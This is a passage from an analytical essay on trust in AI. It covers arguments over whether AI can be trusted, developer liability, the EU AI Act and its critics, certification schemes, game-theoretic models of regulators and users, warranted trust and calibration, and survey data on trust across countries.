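If the argument succeeds, distrusting AI is as much a mistake as trusting it. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023), which rejects the argument, compares the supposed mistake to giving colours to numbers. If it is a mistake, polls that find low trust in AI would be measuring something else, such as an expectation that the tools will fail or distrust of the companies that sell them. A government would have to work out which, because better tools might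 change that expectation but would do little about distrust of the companies.

The third premise may not hold for every system. Ryan was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and today's chatbots can attempt almost anything a user types. But being able to attempt more tasks does not give a system goodwill. Ryan's reason for the premise is that nothing matters to an AI system, and testing what a system can do will not settle whether that is true. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) describes a disagreement among AI safety researchers. Amanda Askell and colleagues treat Claude, a model made by Anthropic, as a suitable object of trust, while Yoshua Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI" whose safety depends on its not being an agent. Whether people can trust an AI system, in Ryan's sense, may come to depend on how its developers build it.

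### Who takes the blame

Bryson and Ryan care about the word "trust" mainly because they fear it moves responsibility away from the people who make AI. Someone who trusts a person and is harmed as a result blames that person. If people see an AI system as what they trusted, they may blame the system, which cannot pay compensation or go to prison.

Bryson points out that legal punishment works because people suffer when they lose status, liberty or property. Nobody knows how to build an AI system that such losses would deter in the same way. If the law treated AI systems as persons, a company could shift its liabilities to them, and Bryson calls such a legal person "the ultimate shell company". She proposes that developers record how they built a system, test it before release and monitor it afterwards, and that they be liable for harm unless they can prove they took this care.

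The philosopher Andreas Matthias has argued that it would be unfair to blame developers for what a learning system does, because nobody controls the system closely enough. Ryan replies that a carmaker cannot avoid responsibility for a crash by saying its self-driving car made the decision. Other manufacturers are already responsible for making sure their products don't cause harm. Ryan thinks it would be good if liability made AI companies more cautious about what they release.

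The case for holding makers liable is strong, whatever anyone calls the technology. Ryan offers no evidence that people who say they trust a self-driving car are less likely to blame its manufacturer after a crash. The European guidelines use the term "trustworthy AI" and still list accountability among their seven requirements. A company could use the phrase "reliable AI" to avoid blame just as easily. The case for liability does imply that anyone asking for trust should say who will answer for a failure, for example by promising to pay if an app gets the dose wrong, rather than just saying "trust our AI".

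### Replies in defence of trusting AI

People often talk about trusting machines. Viehoff (2023) notes that we trust Google Maps to find the fastest route and say we don't trust a robot vacuum cleaner to clean the flat properly. Most participants in experiments seem untroubled when researchers ask them how trustworthy an AI system is. Ryan could reply that these people are using "trust" loosely, to mean reliance. This part of the dispute is mostly about what the word means.

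Hatherley's *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020) recommends talking about "reliable AI" and keeping "trust" for relationships between agents. Zanotti and colleagues disagree, because they think people should want more from an AI system than reliability. They describe AI systems that detect skin cancer as well as doctors do in tests. Some of these systems do significantly worse on dark skin, and it is very hard to reconstruct how any of them reaches a diagnosis, which makes it difficult to say who is responsible for a wrong one. They would therefore call an AI system trustworthy only if it is reliable and also fair, reasonably transparent and subject to human oversight. They treat trust in such a system as a different kind of trust from that between people.

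Oversight and transparency support their view better than the skin example does, because a system that misses cancers on dark skin is simply unreliable for those patients. A patient may want a doctor to be able to overrule even a system that is usually right. "Trustworthy" is then shorthand for a list of requirements, which does no harm as long as people can see the list.

Zanotti and colleagues also describe an account of trust by Ferrario and colleagues that doesn't involve goodwill. A doctor who uses an AI system at first monitors how well it performs, and begins to trust it when she keeps relying on it without checking. This definition suits AI policy because it shows what a campaign for trust might change. Asking people to trust an unproven system, in this sense, means asking them to stop checking it when checks would be most useful.

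Other philosophers say that "trusting AI" means trusting the people and institutions behind it. In an example that Freiman discusses, a woman who crosses a bridge trusts the people who built and maintain it. A strong version of this view holds that she trusts only those people, while a weaker one holds that she trusts the bridge too but, on closer examination, is also trusting people. *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026) similarly attributes trustworthiness to a whole network in which humans still play a fundamental part.

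This reply best explains what governments are asking for. People who use AI in a hospital depend on the developer to report faults, on the hospital to act on them, and on a regulator to notice if neither does. All three can be honest or dishonest, so O'Neill's questions apply to them in the ordinary sense of "trust".

Bryson doesn't want the public to trust corporations and governments either. In slides published by the US National Academies, she writes that citizens should demand transparency and accountability from them instead. O'Neill's Reith Lectures answer this well. Auditors check accounts and the police investigate crimes, but someone has to check them too, and the checking has to stop somewhere. Bryson's own proposals depend on engineers who keep honest records and prosecutors who understand them. Accountability reduces how much people have to take on trust, but it can't replace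 trust altogether.

Freiman expects the phrase "trustworthy AI" to stay in use whatever philosophers say about it, because too many governments and companies already use it. He advises philosophers to spend less effort correcting the phrase and more examining who holds power over AI and whether the public has a say.

### Who decides that a system is trustworthy

O'Neill remarks that "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." This is a problem for the view that developers must prove a system trustworthy before they ask for trust, since complete proof would make the request unnecessary. Testing is also limited before a system has real users. The demand therefore has to be for enough evidence, and somebody has to decide how much that is.

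*The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which draws on discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, found no widespread agreement on what "trustworthy AI" means and traced the disagreement to four worldviews. More testing would satisfy people with only some of these views. If a welfare office had software that flagged fraudulent claims and made few errors, people with a technocratic view, who treat trust as a matter of measurement, might approve it for its low error rate. Those who see trust as a social contract would ask whether claimants had accepted the software and could get an answer from a human being. Critics of power would ask why the state was watching claimants so closely. Pragmatists would want ordinary people to be able to verify for themselves that the software worked.

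Developers know the most about their systems, but they profit from a favourable verdict. Expert committees can struggle to agree on which risks to include. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that the European guidelines only hint at long-term risks such as superintelligence in a footnote, which notes that many members thought these concerns unrealistic. The members who had threatened to resign if the concerns stayed in included an ethicist and a philosopher, although the philosopher had recently been willing to advise Google. Excluding companies from the group would probably not have produced agreement.

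Ordinary users mostly have to rely on audits and certificates, and these can distort what they measure. In her Reith Lectures, O'Neill says that schools have an incentive to choose easier exams, and hospitals to concentrate on the treatments that shorten waiting lists fastest. An AI company that must reach a certain score on a public test has a similar incentive to train its system for the test. O'Neill wants knowledgeable, independent people to examine an institution's work and report on it, instead of reducing it to a standard set of indicators.

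She also suspects that box-ticking accountability has lowered public trust, because reported trust fell during the decades when it spread. That is weak evidence, especially since she says in the 2013 talk that polls show little sign of a long-term decline. Her examples of distorted work are more convincing.

The problem is easier to manage if different people decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a question of values, and whether a system stays within that limit, which is a technical question. The earlier calculation of how sure users need to be before relying on a system requires someone to estimate the harm and the benefit. A company that sells software to a welfare office gets much of the benefit, while claimants bear most of the harm, so the company has an incentive to understate the harm. Claimants should therefore help decide which errors are acceptable, and independent experts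 should test whether the software meets that standard.

Nobody has to ask for trust while an AI system is still being tested. The organisers of a trial can tell volunteers that the system is unproven, have a person check its decisions and promise compensation if it harms them. The volunteers then rely on it for a limited purpose, knowing that it may fail. But requiring systems to pass a trial protects nobody if companies can still sell the ones that fail, so someone also needs the power to keep those systems off the market.

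## The case for enforceable checks and for keeping some distrust

People eat in restaurants without inspecting the kitchen, partly because they believe an inspector would close a dirty one. Supporters of enforceable checks want similar institutions to find and punish failures in AI. They would then leave people to decide for themselves how confident to feel.

### Why the public cannot do the checking

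Knowles and Richards (2021) state this view in full in *The Sanction of Authority*. They point out that researchers who study trust in AI usually imagine someone who examines a particular system, judges how good it is, weighs the risk and decides whether to use it. Ordinary citizens can do almost none of this. When a program rejects a job application, the applicant may never learn that a program was involved. An applicant who did find out could not evaluate the program, or avoid it while still applying for the job.

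Knowles and Richards conclude that people can only trust or distrust AI as a whole, which they call "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules AI companies have to follow and the people with the power to enforce them, rather than the companies themselves. Following the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they say an institution needs signs that people recognise, norms of conduct, and power over those who break the norms. In medicine, patients recognise a doctor's white coat, doctors share rules about how to treat patients, and a medical board can end a doctor's career. AI in 2021 had plenty of published ethical principles, but few agreed ways to show that a system met them and no body of expert auditors with the power to act when a system did not.

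Under the remedy Knowles and Richards propose, developers would first document how they built and tested each system. Outside auditors would read the documents and weed out harmful systems, and over time their decisions would become precedents, much as court judgments do. The public would not need to read the documents. Some researchers compare AI documentation to nutrition labels on food, but Knowles and Richards doubt that ordinary people could use it to make informed choices.

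Knowles and Richards probably go too far when they suggest that explaining the inner workings of AI to the public would reduce trust, because it implies that people have to judge the systems for themselves. They report no experiment on this, and people can tour a power station without concluding that its safety is up to them. If the claim is right, though, some of the Tony Blair Institute's exhibits and lectures might backfire.

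They would rather have officials and companies announce when they withdraw a harmful system, and explain what a certificate tests for. This lets people see enforcement, although a regulator could make a show of punishing a few small firms and leave the large ones alone. Openness can also lower confidence. Britain started publishing annual reports on animal experiments partly to reassure people, and the reports seem to have made them more suspicious of scientists and drug companies. That would be a failure for a government that wants more trust, but one that mainly wants fewer bad systems could accept it as long as the checks were working.

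Knowles and Richards want both, and argue that "seeking to earn trust forces one to become more trustworthy". Like therapeutic trust, this works only if someone can catch a company that merely appears trustworthy. They also think people distrust AI because they sense that nobody guarantees it, but this explanation is untested. It fits the two-thirds of Americans who don't trust their government to regulate AI, but not people who worry mainly about losing their jobs.

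### The EU AI Act and its critics

The AI Act is an ambitious attempt to build an institution of this kind. It bans some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, and puts few obligations on lower-risk systems. Developers of high-risk systems, such as software that decides who gets welfare benefits, must show that they meet the Act's requirements before selling them. They then attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles in Europe. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes this as a division of labour, in which buyers can rely on the mark because regulators oversee the process behind it.

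The best-known criticism comes from Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*. They object that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act treated "trustworthy" as if it meant "having acceptable risks". The proposal mostly let developers judge which risks were acceptable, rather than the people who would bear the harm, such as benefits claimants.

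This complaint is partly about wording. Any regulator who allows a product such as a drug or an airliner on to the market has decided that its risks are acceptable, and a law has to set the limit somewhere. But passing a test before sale does not establish that a system deserves trust. Laux and colleagues think that takes continuing checks and accountability, which the Act partly provides by requiring developers to monitor high-risk systems after sale and report serious incidents. Their point about who decides which risks are acceptable is harder to answer. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* suggests putting laypeople on the boards that assess risk.

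Laux and colleagues also accuse the EU of overselling what the law can do. In 2020, the Commission named a lack of trust as a main factor holding back the use of AI, and promised rules that would give citizens confidence. Laux and colleagues searched two research databases and reviewed 71 papers on trust and AI in the public sector. None of the 33 empirical papers had participants from the EU. Elsewhere, trust depended heavily on the task. People in Japan trusted a government chatbot less with questions about parenting than with questions about sorting rubbish, although the proposed Act classed neither use as high-risk. The Commission therefore had little evidence that the Act would raise trust, though the review doesn't show that it will fail to.

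Their third worry is that people may trust AI systems more or less than the systems deserve. People tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human takes part in its decisions, even if that human has no real influence. A developer could therefore win trust by employing someone to approve whatever the software recommends. Citizens may also avoid a good public service because it uses AI, and a legal label saying "trustworthy" may not bring them back.

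Legislators have since changed the Act. The version they adopted in 2024 lets people complain to a national authority about breaches and gives those affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. It also covers general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026) reported that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

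Fines of this size are the sort of sanction Knowles and Richards asked for. But they apply to the makers of general-purpose models, while national authorities are mainly responsible for high-risk systems such as welfare software. Under Article 43 of the Act, the developers of most high-risk systems still assess their own systems before sale.

### Building distrust into institutions

A law that requires checks still depends on the people who carry them out. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, borrows the "paradox of democracy" from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka. Democracies hold regular elections, divide power and let citizens sue the state because they assume that some officials will be incompetent or corrupt. These precautions make it safer for citizens to trust officials. The distrust is built into the rules, so citizens need not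 feel any themselves, and Laux does not recommend that they should.

Laux applies the idea to the human overseers whom the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Overseers are supposed to catch a program's mistakes, but research suggests that people do this badly, accepting some wrong recommendations and rejecting some good ones. They may lack the skill, or their managers may reward them for getting through cases quickly. Laux therefore wants rules written on the assumption that overseers will fail, whether they take part in decisions or audit them afterwards. The rules follow six principles, each with a drawback.

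| Principle | What it could mean for AI | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | An agency tests whether its overseers really catch mistakes | People disagree about what counts as a mistake, especially over fairness |
| Periodic mandates | Auditors rotate, so they don't depend on one client | New auditors know less about the system |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide together | Groups can amplify their members' errors |
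| Limited powers | Several bodies oversee AI and check one another | A less competent body may end up with the decision |
| Accountability | People can appeal or sue when oversight fails | They first need to know what went wrong |
| Transparency | Agencies publish how oversight works and how well | The information helps only if laypeople can understand it |

The AI Act already includes a collective decision. When remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a street, produces a match, the Act generally requires two people to confirm it. Laux thinks two people are too few to improve on each other's judgement and suggests adding a third.

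Whether a third person would help depends on which mistake matters more. Suppose that each reviewer judges 80% of matches correctly. If two reviewers must both agree, they will confirm only 4% of the false matches, but also only 64% of the true ones. A majority of three will confirm 90% of the true matches and 10% of the false ones. So the two-person rule protects innocent people better, but three reviewers would find more of the people the police are looking for. These figures assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently, and adding reviewers won't help if they all defer to the machine.

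Laux expects the six principles to work better against bad incentives than against incompetence. That seems right, since a second opinion or the threat of a lawsuit can discourage an official from cutting corners but won't teach them how to spot a subtle error in a risk score.

Some political scientists also value distrust as an attitude. Busuioc and Maggetti, in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust*, object to research that seeks to maximise citizens' trust in government AI regardless of how well the systems perform. They warn that this could lead to "manufactured trust", which Maggetti and Busuioc (2025), in *Worthy of Trust?*, explain as inflated trust that does not reflect the systems' quality. They accept that unconditional distrust can make public services less effective, but think some "healthy skepticism" is crucial for keeping AI fair and accountable.

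The warning is a good one, because researchers who judge a chatbot's design only by how much people trust it will prefer a friendly voice to a notice that the chatbot is often wrong. It is harder to say how much scepticism is healthy. In *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik (2024) use the term "watchful trust" and argue that policy has to consider the machine, the people and the institutions together. Someone with watchful trust might use a hospital's AI service but want to know who looks into its errors. This is reasonable, but most people have little time to keep watch, so journalists, courts and patients' groups would have to do much of it.

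### Machines that distrust people

In *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Maggetti (2026) asks whether AI systems should also distrust humans. Here, a system distrusts someone if it gives their instructions less weight, looks for confirmation elsewhere or overrides them. Maggetti does not assume that AI systems have feelings.

Maggetti rewrites two historical events to explore the idea. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In Maggetti's version, an autonomous AI treats the sensor readings as correct and begins to retaliate. In the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, operators pushed a reactor past its safety limits to complete a test. Maggetti imagines an AI that warns them repeatedly but has no power to shut the reactor down, and the reactor still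 explodes.

Maggetti concludes that we should compare the harm each of the two possible errors would cause. A human should have the final say when a false alarm would be catastrophic, as with a nuclear launch, but the machine should be able to act alone when a missed alarm would be catastrophic, as in a reactor.

This is a sensible rule, but the stories don't show that AI needs a capacity for distrust. A simple requirement that radar confirm an attack would have prevented the imagined launch. Chernobyl already had machinery that could overrule people, but the real operators had been able to switch off two automatic shutdown circuits. Maggetti's practical proposals mostly deal with this kind of problem. They include independent confirmation of an attack warning, and a rule that nobody can disable a safety system without two officials and an immediate notice to the regulator. These are ordinary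 examples of institutional distrust and would make sense for a plant with no AI.

A system with the power to overrule people also needs more scrutiny, because its mistakes become harder to stop. Maggetti recognises this and calls it a hard problem for regulation. To check the two stories, Maggetti asked three chatbots about them and found their answers broadly supportive. Their answers add little evidence, since the chatbots had presumably learned from the same histories.

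### Whether public distrust disciplines companies

Knowles and Richards doubt that public distrust puts pressure on AI companies, although people who value distrust usually assume that it puts pressure on someone. Diners can stop going to a bad restaurant, but a job applicant who distrusts an employer's software is not a customer of the firm that sold it. The applicant's distrust costs the firm nothing, so Knowles and Richards would not rely on the market to improve AI.

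Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, used a mathematical model to find conditions in which distrust does lead to safer AI. Their method is evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who are doing better than they are. The model has three groups of players:

- Users either trust an AI system and adopt it, or do neither.
- Developers build either a safe system, which costs extra, or an unsafe one.
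- Regulators either enforce safety rules, which also costs money, or cut corners.

In one set of simulations, a user gains 4 points from a safe system and nothing from refusing to use AI. An unsafe system gives the user 4ε points, where ε is at most 1 and is negative if the system does more harm than good. A developer earns 4 points when a user adopts its system, spends 0.5 if it makes the system safe, and loses 1.5 if a regulator punishes it for an unsafe one. A regulator receives 4 points in funding when a user adopts AI, spends 0.5 on enforcement, and spends another 0.5 if it has to punish a developer.

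If users trust AI whatever regulators do, these are the results:

| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Cuts corners | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Cuts corners | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

In the model, regulators do better by not enforcing the rules, whatever developers do. Without enforcement, developers earn 4 points from an unsafe system and only 3.5 from a safe one, so they build unsafe systems. Users then adopt unsafe AI if it still benefits them and avoid AI altogether if it doesn't. Heavier punishments make no difference, because no regulator imposes them.

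Governments could reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. If the reward is large enough and unsafe AI still gives users some benefit, behaviour in the model can cycle. Regulators enforce the rules, and developers start to comply. Regulators then have nobody to catch, so they stop enforcing. Developers go back to building unsafe systems, which makes enforcement worthwhile again.

The result changes when users adopt AI only if regulators have a good reputation. A regulator that cuts corners now gets nothing, because users stay away, while one that enforces the rules gets 3.5 if the developer is safe. When regulators enforce the rules, developers also do better by building safe systems, which gets them 3.5 instead of 2.5. So users who consider regulators' reputations can bring about safe AI.

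Blanket distrust does not help in the model. Write *x* for the share of users who are willing to adopt AI when regulators do their job, *b* for a regulator's funding and *c* for the cost of enforcement. If developers are already complying, enforcement pays when

*bx* > *c*.

With *b* = 4 and *c* = 0.5, more than one user in eight has to be willing. If everyone refused AI no matter how good the regulators were, the regulators would gain nothing by doing a good job. The cost of enforcement also matters in this formula. In other simulations, Alalawi and colleagues raised *c* to 5, which is more than the regulator can earn in funding even if every user is willing. Careful users then did not bring about safe AI. When unsafe AI would still have done them some good, they were worse off than users who trusted it regardless.

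In the model, if a campaign persuaded careful users to trust AI whatever regulators did, a regulator's reward for cutting corners would rise from 0 back to 4. Regulators would stop enforcing the rules, so the added trust would make AI less safe. Alalawi and colleagues instead recommend helping users to tell which regulators are effective, and paying for governments to build their own expertise.

How far this applies to real life depends on two assumptions. The first is that a regulator's income rises when people use more AI. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), in which language models play a version of the same game, suggests this could happen through taxes on AI products, or because governments spend more on regulation as use grows. This income could also tempt a regulator to protect sales by hiding failures. The model rules that out with its second assumption, that users know how well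 regulators are doing their job. In reality, improving its image might cost a regulator less than improving its inspections.

A more recent model, *Trust or Check?* (2026), deals with users who check on AI companies themselves, and treats trust as checking less often. Making checks easier is important for getting companies to behave well. Otherwise, competition can let them shift more and more risk onto users.

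None of these models refutes Knowles and Richards, because the players in them can refuse AI, and a job applicant or benefits claimant usually can't. Distrust can discipline the makers of an optional chatbot if enough users refuse it when regulators are lax and return when regulators improve. People who can't refuse a system have to use votes, complaints and lawsuits instead. Hospitals, large firms and government departments are probably the buyers best placed to act like the model's careful users, because they can turn a product down and hire someone to study the evidence.

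### Certification, and who checks the certifiers

In July 2026, the Digital Trust Council published *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a proposal aimed largely at such buyers. It argues that companies with safer systems have no reliable way to prove it. It compares the AI market to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones and so will not pay extra for a good one. In a survey it cites of 56 people in venture capital, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

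Asking companies to publish more about their systems may not solve this. A company that describes its product's weaknesses reveals them to rivals and to anyone who wants to sue it, a risk it can avoid by saying little. Readers also have no way to check what companies publish.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing schemes, including the AI Act, voluntary standards and a Swiss consumer label. Most assessed organisations' risk management well, but none required evidence that a system benefits the people it affects. The researchers propose independent certificates based on results. For software that schedules hospital appointments, a certifier might check whether patients were seen sooner, and whether that included patients who struggle with online forms. The certifier would examine the system as the hospital uses it, including the staff and procedures around it, and would keep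 checking after release.

The certificates would have several levels, like green building ratings. At the lowest level, companies could mostly use evidence they already collect, while higher levels would require better proof of benefit. Papakonstantinou and colleagues expect certification to spread if large customers insist on it, which is how SOC 2, an audit of how companies protect customers' data, became almost compulsory without any law. They see certificates as an addition to regulation, and note that Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 to try out independent bodies that verify AI systems.

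Measuring results is better than checking paperwork, because patients and claimants care about results. The lowest level of certificate is less convincing, because a company could get it for good safety practices and openness before it had long-term evidence of how its system affects people. Buyers who notice the seal but not the level might assume that someone has proved the system works. Researchers would need to test how people respond to trust seals, but designers of a scheme should assume that some people will not read the details. Companies with bad systems can also choose not to apply, so a voluntary scheme protects benefits claimants only if their welfare office requires a certificate.

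Certification also moves the problem of trust from the developer to the certifier. Papakonstantinou and colleagues say that certifiers should have no conflict of interest with the AI industry, but someone has to pay them. Laux and colleagues found this problem in the EU's 2021 proposal, which seemed to let developers choose and pay the outside bodies that assessed their systems. A strict body could lose customers to a lenient one. The temptation to be lenient would grow if a few large developers provided most of the work, since losing one might ruin a certifier.

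Papakonstantinou and colleagues recognise that industry could capture certifiers, so they ask for independent oversight, published conflicts of interest, and regular reviews of whether different certifiers reach consistent verdicts. These reviews would expose one lenient certifier among several strict ones, but not if all of them were equally lenient. A regulator could detect shared leniency by sending certifiers systems with planted faults. It could also assign certifiers to developers at random and change them every few years, as Laux's principle of periodic mandates suggests. All these measures cost money, and in the model by Alalawi and colleagues, enforcement breaks down when it becomes too expensive.

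The checking also has to stop somewhere, as O'Neill argues, but a scheme can make sure that the checkers have different interests and that people harmed by a failure can find out about it and sue. Certifiers could help by publishing how many applications they refuse and how many certificates they withdraw, because buyers have little reason to believe that a certifier would turn away a paying customer until it has done so.

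## How to tell whether trust follows reliability

A certificate, an advertisement or a year of correct answers can make someone equally confident in an AI system, so the level of trust alone does not show what caused it. Jacovi and colleagues define warranted trust as trust caused by trustworthiness. To test for it, they propose that researchers change how good the system is and see whether people's trust changes too.

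### The test for warranted trust

Trust here always means trust that a model will keep to a particular contract. People who distrust the model believe it can't keep the contract, so they refuse to be vulnerable to it. Someone who has never thought about the model neither trusts nor distrusts it.

The contract can be accuracy on certain kinds of case rather than high accuracy overall. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation shows that most of its mistakes fall in one kind of case, people can sensibly trust it with the other kinds, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

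People can have good grounds for trusting a model if they understand its reasoning or have evidence of how it behaves. Jacovi and colleagues call the first kind of trust "intrinsic". A patient might trust a doctor in this way for citing respectable studies. Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand how the model really reaches its answers and to recognise that method as sound. A layperson may follow every step of a simple model and still gain no intrinsic trust in it, because they don't know how an expert would decide. The father with the medicine bottle is in this position, since he can't say how anyone should read a language he doesn't know.

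Trust based on a system's behaviour, or "extrinsic" trust, is like trust in a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The evidence can come from experts' opinions, results in real use or tests on prepared examples. It is reliable only to the extent that the cases examined resemble those the system will face later. If a company tests a label-reading app on clean, printed labels, it learns little about how the app handles crumpled ones in a dim kitchen. Real use provides realistic cases, but often nobody records the right answers.

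The test for warranted trust has three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for example by making it worse or by replacing its answers with perfect ones.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

Suppose two fathers use the translation app, which reads 95% of labels correctly, and both believe it is about 95% accurate. One checks five translations a week with a bilingual colleague and finds a mistake about once a month. The other has never checked, but he likes the design and his guess happens to be right. Then an update cuts the app's accuracy to 80%. The first father starts finding a mistake about every week and loses confidence, while the second still believes the app is 95% accurate. A researcher who compared each man's trust with the app's accuracy before the update would have found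 that both matched, although the second man's did so only by luck.

This kind of luck is probably common. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that people form impressions of AI systems from limited information, much as they judge strangers from a few cues. Engineers cannot program people's trust in a system, even if they can make the system reliable.

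The test is hard to run on products in real use. Researchers can secretly make a model worse in a laboratory game, but they can't do that to an app that parents use to work out their children's medicine doses. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that methods for judging whether trust is warranted are underdeveloped.

A fair test also has to last long enough for institutions to react. Many people trust a product because they believe a regulator would remove a bad one. If researchers made the app worse on Monday and questioned such a person on Tuesday, the answer would be the same as before, and the trust would look unwarranted. But if the regulator would find the fault and announce it within a month, this person's trust does depend on the app's quality, with a delay.

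For public trust, changing the institution would be at least as useful a test. If a regulator quietly halved its inspections and public confidence stayed the same, that confidence did not depend on the inspections. Jacovi and colleagues do not extend their definition this far. They treat trust in an AI developer as trust between people, which they think is harder to judge because a capable, well-meaning person can still fail you for a reason like catching a cold. That is a good reason not to condemn a regulator for missing one fault, but one can still ask what public confidence in the regulator depends on.

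### Calibration, resolution and specificity

The test shows whether trust responds to reliability, but not whether it responds by the right amount or to the right thing. Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't intervene when its navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust matches a machine's capabilities.

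**Calibration** is whether the level of trust matches the level of capability. The ship's crew trusted too much and the paper workers too little.

**Resolution** is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose one app reads 70% of labels correctly and another reads 99%, but a user expects 84% from the first and 85% from the second. The user's average expectation is right, but the two expectations are so close that they barely help the user choose between the apps.

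**Specificity** is whether people trust the right function at the right time. If an app reads 98% of printed labels correctly but only 60% of handwritten ones, a user who expects 79% from both trusts it too little on printed labels and too much on handwritten ones, even though 79% is the correct average for an even mix. Trust should also change when circumstances do, for instance after an update.

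These distinctions matter for policy because a message about "AI" can improve calibration on average without improving resolution or specificity. A country could reach the ideal average level of trust while its citizens relied on bad systems and avoided good ones, and polls about AI in general would not reveal the problem.

A trusting disposition may not stop people from noticing when a system fails. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53% of its failures, compared with 19% for those who scored low. Lee and See call this result unexpected, and it comes from only one condition of the experiment. But they also cite research on trust between people in which trusting individuals were no more gullible than others and were better at predicting who would prove trustworthy. If the same holds for AI, making people warier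 in general would not help them spot its mistakes.

### What each mistake costs

Whether trust is too high or too low for practical purposes depends on the stakes. Using a system pays when *p*, the chance that it works, exceeds *H*/(*B* + *H*), the threshold worked out earlier from its benefit *B* and harm *H*. The average gain from each use is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*.

If *B* = 1 and *H* = 9, the threshold is 0.9. If the evidence supports *p* = 0.8 but a campaign persuades people that *p* is 0.95, they will use the system and lose an average of 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.0 per use. If *p* is instead 0.97 but people believe it is 0.85, they will refuse a system that would have gained them an average of 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 9 = 0.7 per use.

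In this example, a refusal loses nearly as much as a mistaken use, which supports the Tony Blair Institute's point that misplaced distrust does real harm. But the loss has little to do with how wrong people's beliefs are. A false belief does damage only when it puts people on the wrong side of the threshold, and the damage then depends on how far the truth is from the threshold. Someone who believes the system's reliability is 0.91 when it is 0.99 is eight points out but loses nothing, because using the system is still the right choice. If the reliability is actually 0.89, the same person is only two points out but loses 0.1 with every use.

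So a government that simply tried to close the gap between public trust and reliability would have the wrong goal, because it would treat trust that is ten points too high and trust that is ten points too low as equally bad. With these stakes, the worst result of trusting too much is using a system that never works, which means a harm of 9 each time, while the worst result of trusting too little is refusing a perfect one, which means a lost benefit of 1. For a tool that suggests appointment times, the benefit might be 9 and the harm 1. People should then try it even if it probably won't work, and too much caution is the worse mistake.

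A general campaign raises trust in good and bad systems alike. Suppose the two systems above are both on the market, people can't tell them apart, and a campaign raises belief in both from 0.85 to 0.95. People start using both, gaining 0.7 from each use of the good system and losing 1.0 from each use of the bad one, so the campaign does more good than harm only if the good system accounts for more than 59% of uses. The practical value of resolution is that people with information separating the two systems could have the gain without the loss.

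The calculation requires an estimate of *p*, which is hard to get, and it treats benefit and harm as if they fell on the same person. Suppose a welfare office uses a system with *p* = 0.8. When the system works, the office gains 1. When it fails, the office loses only 1, in staff time, and a claimant loses 8. The office's own threshold is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so it uses the system. On average, the office gains 0.6 per case and claimants lose 1.6. This can happen even if the officials know the exact failure rate and their trust passes every test described so far. Well-placed trust protects people from their own mistakes about a system, but claimants who had no choice about its use need rights against the office.

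### Why stated trust differs so much between countries

People in India and Britain can use the same chatbots, but they report very different levels of trust in AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the Melbourne and KPMG study that the Tony Blair Institute cites on overreliance at work, surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In India, 76% of respondents were willing to trust AI, compared with 42% in the UK and 41% in the US.

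Differences in the tools probably explain little of this gap. Among employees who used AI at work, 71% in emerging economies and 70% in advanced ones used free public tools. Gillespie and colleagues did not measure how well these tools work in Hindi or Tamil. If the tools make more mistakes in those languages than in English, the gap would run in the opposite direction if trust followed reliability.

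The survey's average scores give some clues about what the gap does track.

| | India | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to trust AI (out of 7) | 5.2 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Expected benefits (out of 5) | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Perceived risks (out of 5) | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Adequacy of current laws and safeguards (out of 7) | 5.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Has had some AI training or education | 64% | 27% | 28% |

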